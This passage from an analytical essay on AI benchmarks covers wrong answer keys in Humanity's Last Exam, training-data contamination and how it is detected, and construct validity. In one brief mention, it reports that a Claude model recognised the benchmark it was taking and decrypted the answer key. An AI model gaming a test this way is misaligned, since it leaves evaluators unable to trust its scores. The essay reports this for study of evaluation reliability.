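That July, the research lab FutureHouse published an audit that found many more errors. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the lab examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the share of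 contradicted answers as 29% and reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The organisers report lower figures in their Nature paper. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions, used the results to fix similar problems elsewhere, then repeated the process with another 200. Their final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that FutureHouse's method resembled this single-reviewer count. They write that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, and some ask only for the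 most plausible of the listed options.

These are fair objections to a literature search, but the problem is still not small. Even 15.4% is more than twice the share of faulty items that the MMLU-Redux audit estimated for MMLU. The organisers also included each disputed question's original author in the discussion, and that author had a reason to defend the question. An answer that rests on unpublished experiments may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

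*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba and its Qwen model team, is the largest correction so far. Specialists and several AI models checked the question, answer and worked solution of all 2,500 items. The team accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. It labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, often because it lacked the expertise to judge them. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 revised items had wrong answers.

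The published scores can be used to estimate how many revisions affected scoring. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some changes only repaired symbols or formatting, so the share of items with wrong answer keys is lower. The rise in scores is also limited as evidence that the revisions corrected errors, because models helped to flag errors and propose repairs. Although human specialists made the final decisions, this could have pulled the new answers towards answers that models tend to give.

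One revised question concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the second model accepts a token if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run such a system might well prefer the original. The question doesn't clearly specify whether the answer should reflect theory or practice, so rewriting it would resolve the ambiguity better than changing the answer does.

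*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) reported wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. The sample was limited to text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and were not multiple choice.

| Check | Items | Method | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, per Ríos | 321 in chemistry and biology | AI literature search and specialists | about 30% contradicted by research |
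| HLE organisers | sample of 200 | students solved them, then discussion to consensus | 15.4% |
| HLE organisers | biology, chemistry and health subset | several reviewers | 18%, or 25% if one dissent counts |
| Zhai and colleagues | text-only items | specialists and AI models | about 26% with a changed question or answer |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | close manual review | 16% |

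The methods measure different things, but every estimate of the share of disputed questions is at least 15%. A test-taker who knew every correct answer but was marked wrong on every disputed question would score between 70% and 85%. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach that limit.

Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. Models taking HLE must state their confidence in each answer, and when the key is wrong, a correct answer given with high confidence is scored as a confident error. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, correcting the text-only set lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45 to 36, on a scale where zero is perfect.

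### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, lists these scores:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | not listed |

The table predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 65.0% score on HLE belongs to Claude Fable 5.1, but some secondary reports attribute it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the adjacent column.

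jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reproduces HLE scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a model. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and 57.9%. Tools such as web search added 5.5 points for Mythos 5 and 8.1 for Opus 4.8, so both models achieved most of their scores without them.

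Safeguards complicate these comparisons. Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 version explains that the Fable form has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with a fallback setting that can pass flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of all tasks, mostly on science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in another firm's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, but 55.56% if every refusal counted as a failure. The higher score includes answers from a second model, and the lower one reflects Anthropic's safety policy more than Fable 5's knowledge of science.

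GPQA Diamond can no longer separate the best models. The highest and lowest scores in OpenAI's table differ by 3.4 points, or about seven questions, which sampling error alone could explain. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

LabIndex also reports an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions, yet GPT-6 Astra missed only eight. Either the estimate is too high, or the model matched the answer key on at least half of the invalid questions. It could have done so by inferring what the question writers meant, as specialists often can, or because the answer key had leaked. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions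 Were Broken* summarises an audit that attributed an apparent limit of 92% to 93% on Diamond to faulty questions. Models have since passed that level on the uncorrected test.

### Difficulty, obscurity and expertise

A question is difficult for a group if few of its members answer it correctly. Only some of the reasons for this involve expertise. The question may depend on an obscure fact, require a long chain of reasoning, or have a wrong answer key, in which case even a perfect test-taker would be marked wrong.

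HLE contains examples of most of these. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A student who had just read the right paper would know the answer, even though an experienced ornithologist might not. Another defines a random process on a graph and asks for which kinds of graph it behaves well. The question includes every definition needed, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A third asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, which is routine work for a handful of scholars but impossible for almost everyone else. The organisers' guidelines explicitly allowed questions about trivia and local customs.

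GPQA measures expertise more directly than HLE because it compared specialists with able people from other fields on the same questions. The specialists scored 31 points higher, which shows that training in the field helps. HLE's filter shows only that certain models failed the questions in 2024. A model's rise from 25% to 60% on HLE could come from better reasoning, a larger store of rare facts, or both, and the total score can't show how much each contributed.

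### From expert answers to expert competence

If a model outscores specialists on expert questions, concluding that it has an expert's competence requires several premises, some much better supported than others.

Before drawing conclusions from a score, we need to know that the questions are sound and that the model hadn't seen the answers. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra scores 96%, 15 points above the higher of the two baselines for human specialists. Faulty questions can't explain a lead that large, but memorised answers could.

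Another premise is that answering these questions takes an expert's knowledge and reasoning. GPQA provides good evidence for this, because non-specialists with motivation, time and web access still got most questions wrong. Their results are weaker evidence about models, which may pick up cues in the answer options that people miss. This objection applies less to HLE, where only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice.

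The last premise is that the ability to answer such questions makes up most of an expert's competence. Universities and professional bodies assume something similar when they certify people by examination. There is also direct evidence that the strongest models can go beyond exams and help with problems that have no answer key. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower that bound to 186. A defender of the inference can argue that the knowledge and reasoning that exams measure are the scarce part of expertise, and that a model can supply the rest once it has tools and time.

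Exam scores help predict people's other skills partly because of the training candidates do beforehand. Someone who passes a doctoral examination in chemistry has usually spent years in a laboratory, choosing experiments and finding out why they failed. A model can reach the same score without that experience, so the link between the score and other skills has to be tested again. OpenAI's table suggests that the link is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond, but on Terminal-Bench Science, where models carry out scientific tasks through a computer's command line, Sol scores 22.4% and Astra scores 64.6%.

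Both exams also leave out everyday parts of an expert's work, such as choosing a question, deciding whether it has an answer and gathering the facts needed to reach it. An anatomist who had forgotten how many tendons attach to the hummingbird's bone would dissect a specimen. A good referee would send back the speculative decoding question and ask whether it was about the theory or the hardware. On HLE, that reply would score zero, while a confident guess at what the writer meant might earn a point. HLE's organisers acknowledge that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Epoch AI proposes testing models on open problems and on work that professionals already judge, such as conference papers and law review articles.

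## Contamination: when the test was in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is the main alternative explanation for scores such as GPT-6 Astra's 96% on GPQA Diamond. Public benchmarks leak easily into training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: web crawlers collect the benchmark's files, blog posts and worked solutions repeat the questions, fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and some developers add test items to climb leaderboards. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks spread quickly to other repositories, forums and datasets.

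### What counts as contamination

A model can also learn the tested facts legitimately. If it learned from an anatomy textbook that the inferior thyroid artery supplies the parathyroid glands, it has most of the knowledge needed for the MMLU question about thyroid surgery, and it could answer a new question on the subject. It may get the new question wrong if it has only seen the MMLU question next to its answer.

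Training on practice items is a borderline case of contamination. Like a student who works through old exam papers, the model hasn't seen the test itself. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) still counts training on one half of a benchmark as "domain-level contamination" of the other half. The narrower definition excludes this, but such training can raise a model's score by more than it raises the model's ability.

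Choosing a model version by its test score inflates that score even if no test questions leaked into the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 2.6 points above its true level. Repeating a test and keeping the best result has a similar effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.

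A paraphrased or translated item counts as contamination if it gives away the same answer. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that matching surface text easily misses translations.

It is hard to tell whether a training example is a paraphrase of a test item or ordinary teaching material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", differently worded examples from which a model could learn to solve a test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. But one of the MBPP tasks is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise for beginners. Practising it is a normal part of learning to program,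 so the 100% figure partly reflects how ordinary MBPP's tasks are.

When a model finds the answer key through a web search during the test, researchers call it search-time contamination. This has the same effect on the score as contamination in the strict sense, although nothing leaked into the training data. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

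### How much a leak adds to a score

If a model has memorised a fraction f of the items and answers a share p of the rest correctly, its score is

f + (1 − f)p

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's items and would score 70% without the leak. Its score is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%, so the leak adds six points. The gain equals f(1 − p), where f is the fraction memorised and p is the score without the leak, so it shrinks as the model improves. At p = 0.95, the same leak adds only one point, because the model would have answered most of the memorised items correctly anyway.

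The same arithmetic applies to search-time contamination, in which an agent finds test answers online while taking the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an open search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. It found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam set. It scored 84% on questions where it had found only pages associated with benchmarks, without the question or answer. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions without the leak, and got them all right with it, the leak added about 0.24 × 0.16, or four percentage points.

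A model may not memorise an answer it sees in training. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out. He trained two versions of each model and showed each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to between 28% and 36%. The gain was almost as large on paraphrased tasks. By the formula above, the models had retained only 4% to 14% of the answers, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. These figures would differ under other training settings.

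In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues got a different result for paraphrases. They trained small models from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics that requires written solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to accuracy, while about 100 copies raised it to near the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought accuracy back down to almost zero. Their largest model had 344 million parameters and could hardly do mathematics, so it could only reproduce whole solutions from memory. Singh's models, by contrast, needed to retain only one association per task, which a paraphrase left intact.

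Spiesberger and colleagues found a third pattern, which they call shallow generalization, where training on versions of some of a benchmark's problems can make a model better at that benchmark in particular. They fine-tuned larger models on data in which about four examples in 10,000 were rewritten versions of problems from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR problems that had no counterpart in the training data. In related experiments, training on duplicates mostly did not improve scores on similar benchmarks. Their search of Olmo 3's data had found no MuSR duplicates, so this effect doesn't explain Olmo 3's own MuSR score.

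### Four ways to detect it

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for text overlap. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the test and the training data, and for GPT-4 it searched for matching strings of 50 characters. This method requires access to the training data, and it catches copies much better than paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A careful overlap search can still find serious errors. The same study found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

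An outsider can instead hide part of an item and ask the model to complete it. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave models MMLU questions without the options, and some models reproduced the original options exactly. An exact match is strong evidence of contamination if the options are distinctive, but a model could produce a sequence such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 without having seen the item. A failure proves little, because a model may have learned the answer from the item without being able to reproduce its text, or may not follow the instruction.

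A third method uses the order of the items. A model that was not trained on a benchmark's file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the file in its original order, then repeats this for, say, 99 random orders. Without exposure, the original order would have a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. Singh credits this approach to Oren and colleagues (2024) and notes that its false-positive rate is exact. But it needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold. It also misses a leak if the training data contained the items in a different order.

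The fourth method compares scores on the old test with scores on freshly written items. It works on any model and directly measures contamination's effect on the score, but a lower score on the new items indicates contamination only if they are as hard as the old ones.

Newer statistical methods haven't solved the problem for commercial models. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, asked models to predict selected words of a text, with and without related passages placed before it. These passages tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text but disrupt recall of memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished datasets the models had seen in training from those they hadn't with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

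It then failed on five leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method barely distinguished datasets that were probably in the training data from text from 2026. It found no sign of MMLU contamination in any of the five, but they may still have been trained on MMLU. Strong models already predict most of MMLU's text correctly, which leaves few words for the method to work with. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) likewise reports that no method it tested could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had trained on.

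### Re-testing models on new questions

The cleanest early comparison used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems to match GSM8k, a public set from 2021, in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not harder.

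The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. Phi-2 dropped by six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

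Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a broader decline with GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Scores fell consistently, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Five of the eight showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats.

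The re-analysis undermines the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were free of contamination. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect.

MMLU-CF appears to show a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, selected 20,000, and altered them so that memorised answers would be less useful. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but only 73.4% on the new test. Their results for intermediate versions of the questions show where the 14.6 points went:

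| Questions | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% |
| MMLU-CF before the alterations | 79.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% |
| Reworded, with options shuffled | 77.9% |
| Also with "None of the other choices" added to some | 73.4% |

More than half of the drop, 8.2 points, came from switching to different questions, which Zhao and colleagues had chosen to be harder. Rewording and shuffling, which should hurt a model that relies on memory but not one that understands the question, lowered the score by only 1.9 points. The last change makes the questions harder even for someone who has never seen them.

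### Replacing the right answer

Several studies have tested this last change on its own. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers", so a model could no longer recognise the right answer and had to rule out the other options. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU. GPT-4o dropped from 84% to 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

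They read this as a sign that models rely heavily on recall. But accuracy also fell by 50% when they ran the same test on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Contamination can hardly explain that drop, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the drop on MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% also suggests another cause. If the model could no longer use a memorised answer and simply guessed, it would have scored about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the new option.

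*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the least bad one, even when all of them are wrong. Training can correct much of this. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, and fine-tuning raised it to 57.7%. Reasoning models also did better in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' tests. On MMLU, o3-mini lost 27% of its accuracy and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 17%.

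### Private, dated and generated tests

Keeping a test private is the most direct protection, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions. The audits that found wrong answers in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam were possible because those questions were public. The protection is also incomplete, since testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues assumed that developers don't train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case that assumption was wrong. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independent families of open models reached 95%. MMLU-CF compromises by publishing 10,000 questions and keeping another 10,000 secret. Models scored almost the same on both halves at first, so a growing advantage on the public half would suggest that its questions had entered the training data.

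Another option is to use only questions that appeared after the model's training ended. LiveBench takes questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles, while LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems. Anyone can inspect the questions, but testers have to keep finding new ones, and scores from different years are hard to compare. Testers also need to know when training ended, which the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published.

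Software can easily generate new items from templates, as in GSM-Symbolic, and planning researchers do something similar when they rename the objects in a puzzle. Anyone can inspect the generator, but the items cover only a narrow range of problems, and their difficulty can change without anyone noticing, as happened with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

### What developers disclose

*Section 6*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found items from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in the training data. The model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on new variants, so the leak didn't visibly raise its score. Anthropic left out another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same site, describes how a Claude model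 rated each solution to the software repair tasks in SWE-bench for signs of memorisation. Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect solutions.

Corrections for answers found online have also been small. Anthropic flagged 11 leaked answers in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. With the leaks blocked, the model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported a drop from 82.62% to 82.07%.

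Developers vary in how much they disclose about contamination, and outsiders can check little of it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI or Google. It also found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data, and that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest results. According to its change log, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now identifies which alignment tests the company built after training the model. This is a simple and useful disclosure that developers could make for every benchmark they report.

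### How much of the rise contamination explains

Memorised test items explain only a small part of the rise in scores. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 88.0%. If memorisation alone had caused that rise, GPT-4o would have memorised 79% of the items and been no better than GPT-3 on the rest. It would then have scored about 44% on new questions of similar difficulty, but it scored 79.8% on MMLU-CF's harder questions before they were altered. Even if contamination caused the whole 8.2-point gap between GPT-4o's two scores, it would account for less than a fifth of the rise. MMLU-CF's questions also came from public websites and could have been in the training data, but rewording them lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.2 points.

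Contamination matters more when comparing models. The eight points some models lost on GSM1k are enough to change a ranking. Small models that developers tuned for leaderboards deserve the most suspicion. Individual scores can also be less certain than the general trend. GPQA Diamond is small enough for a model to memorise completely, and current detection methods could not rule that out for a commercial model. However, memorised answers can't explain results on open problems, such as GPT-6 Astra's work on prime gaps.

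Training on similar items is harder to assess because it would raise scores on both GSM8k and GSM1k, which are so similar that people can barely tell them apart. A model that passes such a comparison can solve new problems of that type, but it may have learned little that carries over to other tests of the same ability, as in the MuSR experiment.

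## Construct validity: whether one score stands for one ability

A model can score well on questions it did not see in training and still lack the ability the benchmark's name suggests. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They learned to collect several kinds of evidence about what a test score means. Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models, and they disagree about whether benchmarks measure many abilities or mostly one.

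### An idea from psychology

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explains the main new idea in the committee's report. The paper describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a researcher says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead.

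More data can help decide between the two explanations. In the example, test scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, although they probably would if the test measured ambition. No single figure proves that the test measures anxiety, but together they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

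*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), which restates the view of his 1989 handbook chapter, argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. On this view, MMLU can be judged valid only for a particular conclusion drawn from its scores. Messick names two main ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or something unrelated to the ability may affect the score. For instance, hard-to-read questions make a chemistry exam too difficult for poor readers, and clues in the answer options make it too easy for anyone who notices them.

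### Four kinds of evidence for one claim

Suppose a developer reports a high score on the AIME, an American mathematics exam, and concludes that its model is good at mathematics.

Content evidence concerns whether a test's items fairly sample the field. Ideally, the test's makers define the whole range of relevant tasks and sample from it systematically. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in the AIME. Candidates take it without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

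Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same ability. For example, a model that scores above average on the AIME should also score above average on FrontierMath. Discriminant evidence requires tests of different abilities. As Kearns explains, scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia. If all the scores correlate equally, the developer has no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. A low correlation between two mathematics tests is harder to interpret, because either test could be flawed, or "mathematics" might not be a single ability.

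Predictive evidence shows that the score predicts something people care about outside the test. Kearns's examples are filing taxes, pricing insurance and teaching children. To check the first, the developer could record several models' AIME scores, have each model complete the same tax returns, and see whether the higher scorers make fewer errors. The test doesn't have to resemble the job. Cronbach and Meehl note that a block test may predict something that matters to an employer's business, even if the employer has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks.

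### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticised researchers for treating a few popular benchmarks as measures of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow no system (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

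Their two main examples are GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, partly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. All the tasks involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. They don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation or working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of its images came from the US, and only about 1% each from China and India.

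Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because nobody has defined "language understanding" well enough to draw a fair sample of tasks from it. Averaging scores across tasks is also a problem, because tasks need different levels of accuracy. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. Companies still advertise such averages as signs of general progress. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

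Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks. They recommend studying broader abilities with other methods, such as analysing a model's errors and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

Their argument about content is convincing, because a haphazard collection of tasks can't represent all of language. But such a collection might still predict how models perform on other language tasks, just as the block test might predict good work. Similarly, according to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Testing whether benchmark scores predict one another requires data, which the history of how researchers built and used the benchmarks doesn't provide.

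### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed those that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

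The reviewers recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded. Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the results:

| Recommendation | What it involves | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | State its scope and measure its parts separately | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
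| Measure only that ability | Test side skills, such as formatting, on their own | 21.1% required structured output, such as a particular file format |
| Use representative items | Sample from a defined range of tasks | 12.3% used only items that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used some |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare results | 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks |
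| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks and hold some items back | no figure |
| Compare models statistically | Report the uncertainty of scores | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse errors | Check whether failures reflect the intended ability | no figure |
| Justify validity | Explain why the tasks measure the ability | 53.4% gave some evidence |

Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks, and only about a third compared their results with a human baseline or with other benchmarks of the same ability. A paper without such comparisons provides no convergent evidence.

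Bean and colleagues illustrated the recommendations by applying them to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its makers also present it as a test of reasoning, but the evidence for that claim is weaker because the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, and the score doesn't separate the two.

The percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, which is only a rough guide to how good their benchmarks are, since a sound test may come with a poor justification. Some of the reviewers' questions called for judgment. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the figure for contested definitions, because it is easier to see whether a paper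 reports a margin of error than whether experts agree on a concept. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

Safety benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for known risks that their makers had defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate, which doesn't distinguish minor harms from serious ones.

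A failure rate also doesn't measure how often users will encounter the problem. To estimate this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, and sexual ones 5.93%. The estimated rates are 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000 queries, for self-harm and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 1 in 110, for sexual content. (The published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The refusal rates differ by 13 points, but the estimated rates in use differ by a factor of about 800. These estimates hold only if the model refuses real requests as often as test requests,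 which someone would have to check.

### Item response theory

A percentage score gives every item the same weight, however hard it is. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together, using a table of which test-takers answered which items correctly. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

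Here θ is the test-taker's ability, a is the item's discrimination, and b is its difficulty, which is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, θ = 1 and b = 0, then P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

Discrimination (a) is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 answers this item correctly 73% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 does so 27% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. One answer to the more discriminating item is therefore stronger evidence of which model is better.

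Software finds the values of a, b and θ that best fit the observed answers. Since ability has no natural zero, researchers usually set the average to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. A three-parameter version adds a guessing floor, c, and replaces P with c + (1 − c)P. For a four-option question, this raises the 73% in the example to 80%.

Wrong answer keys make items look hard. Paquin and Jain found that the MMLU items flagged as having errors in the MMLU-Redux audit had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the other audited items.

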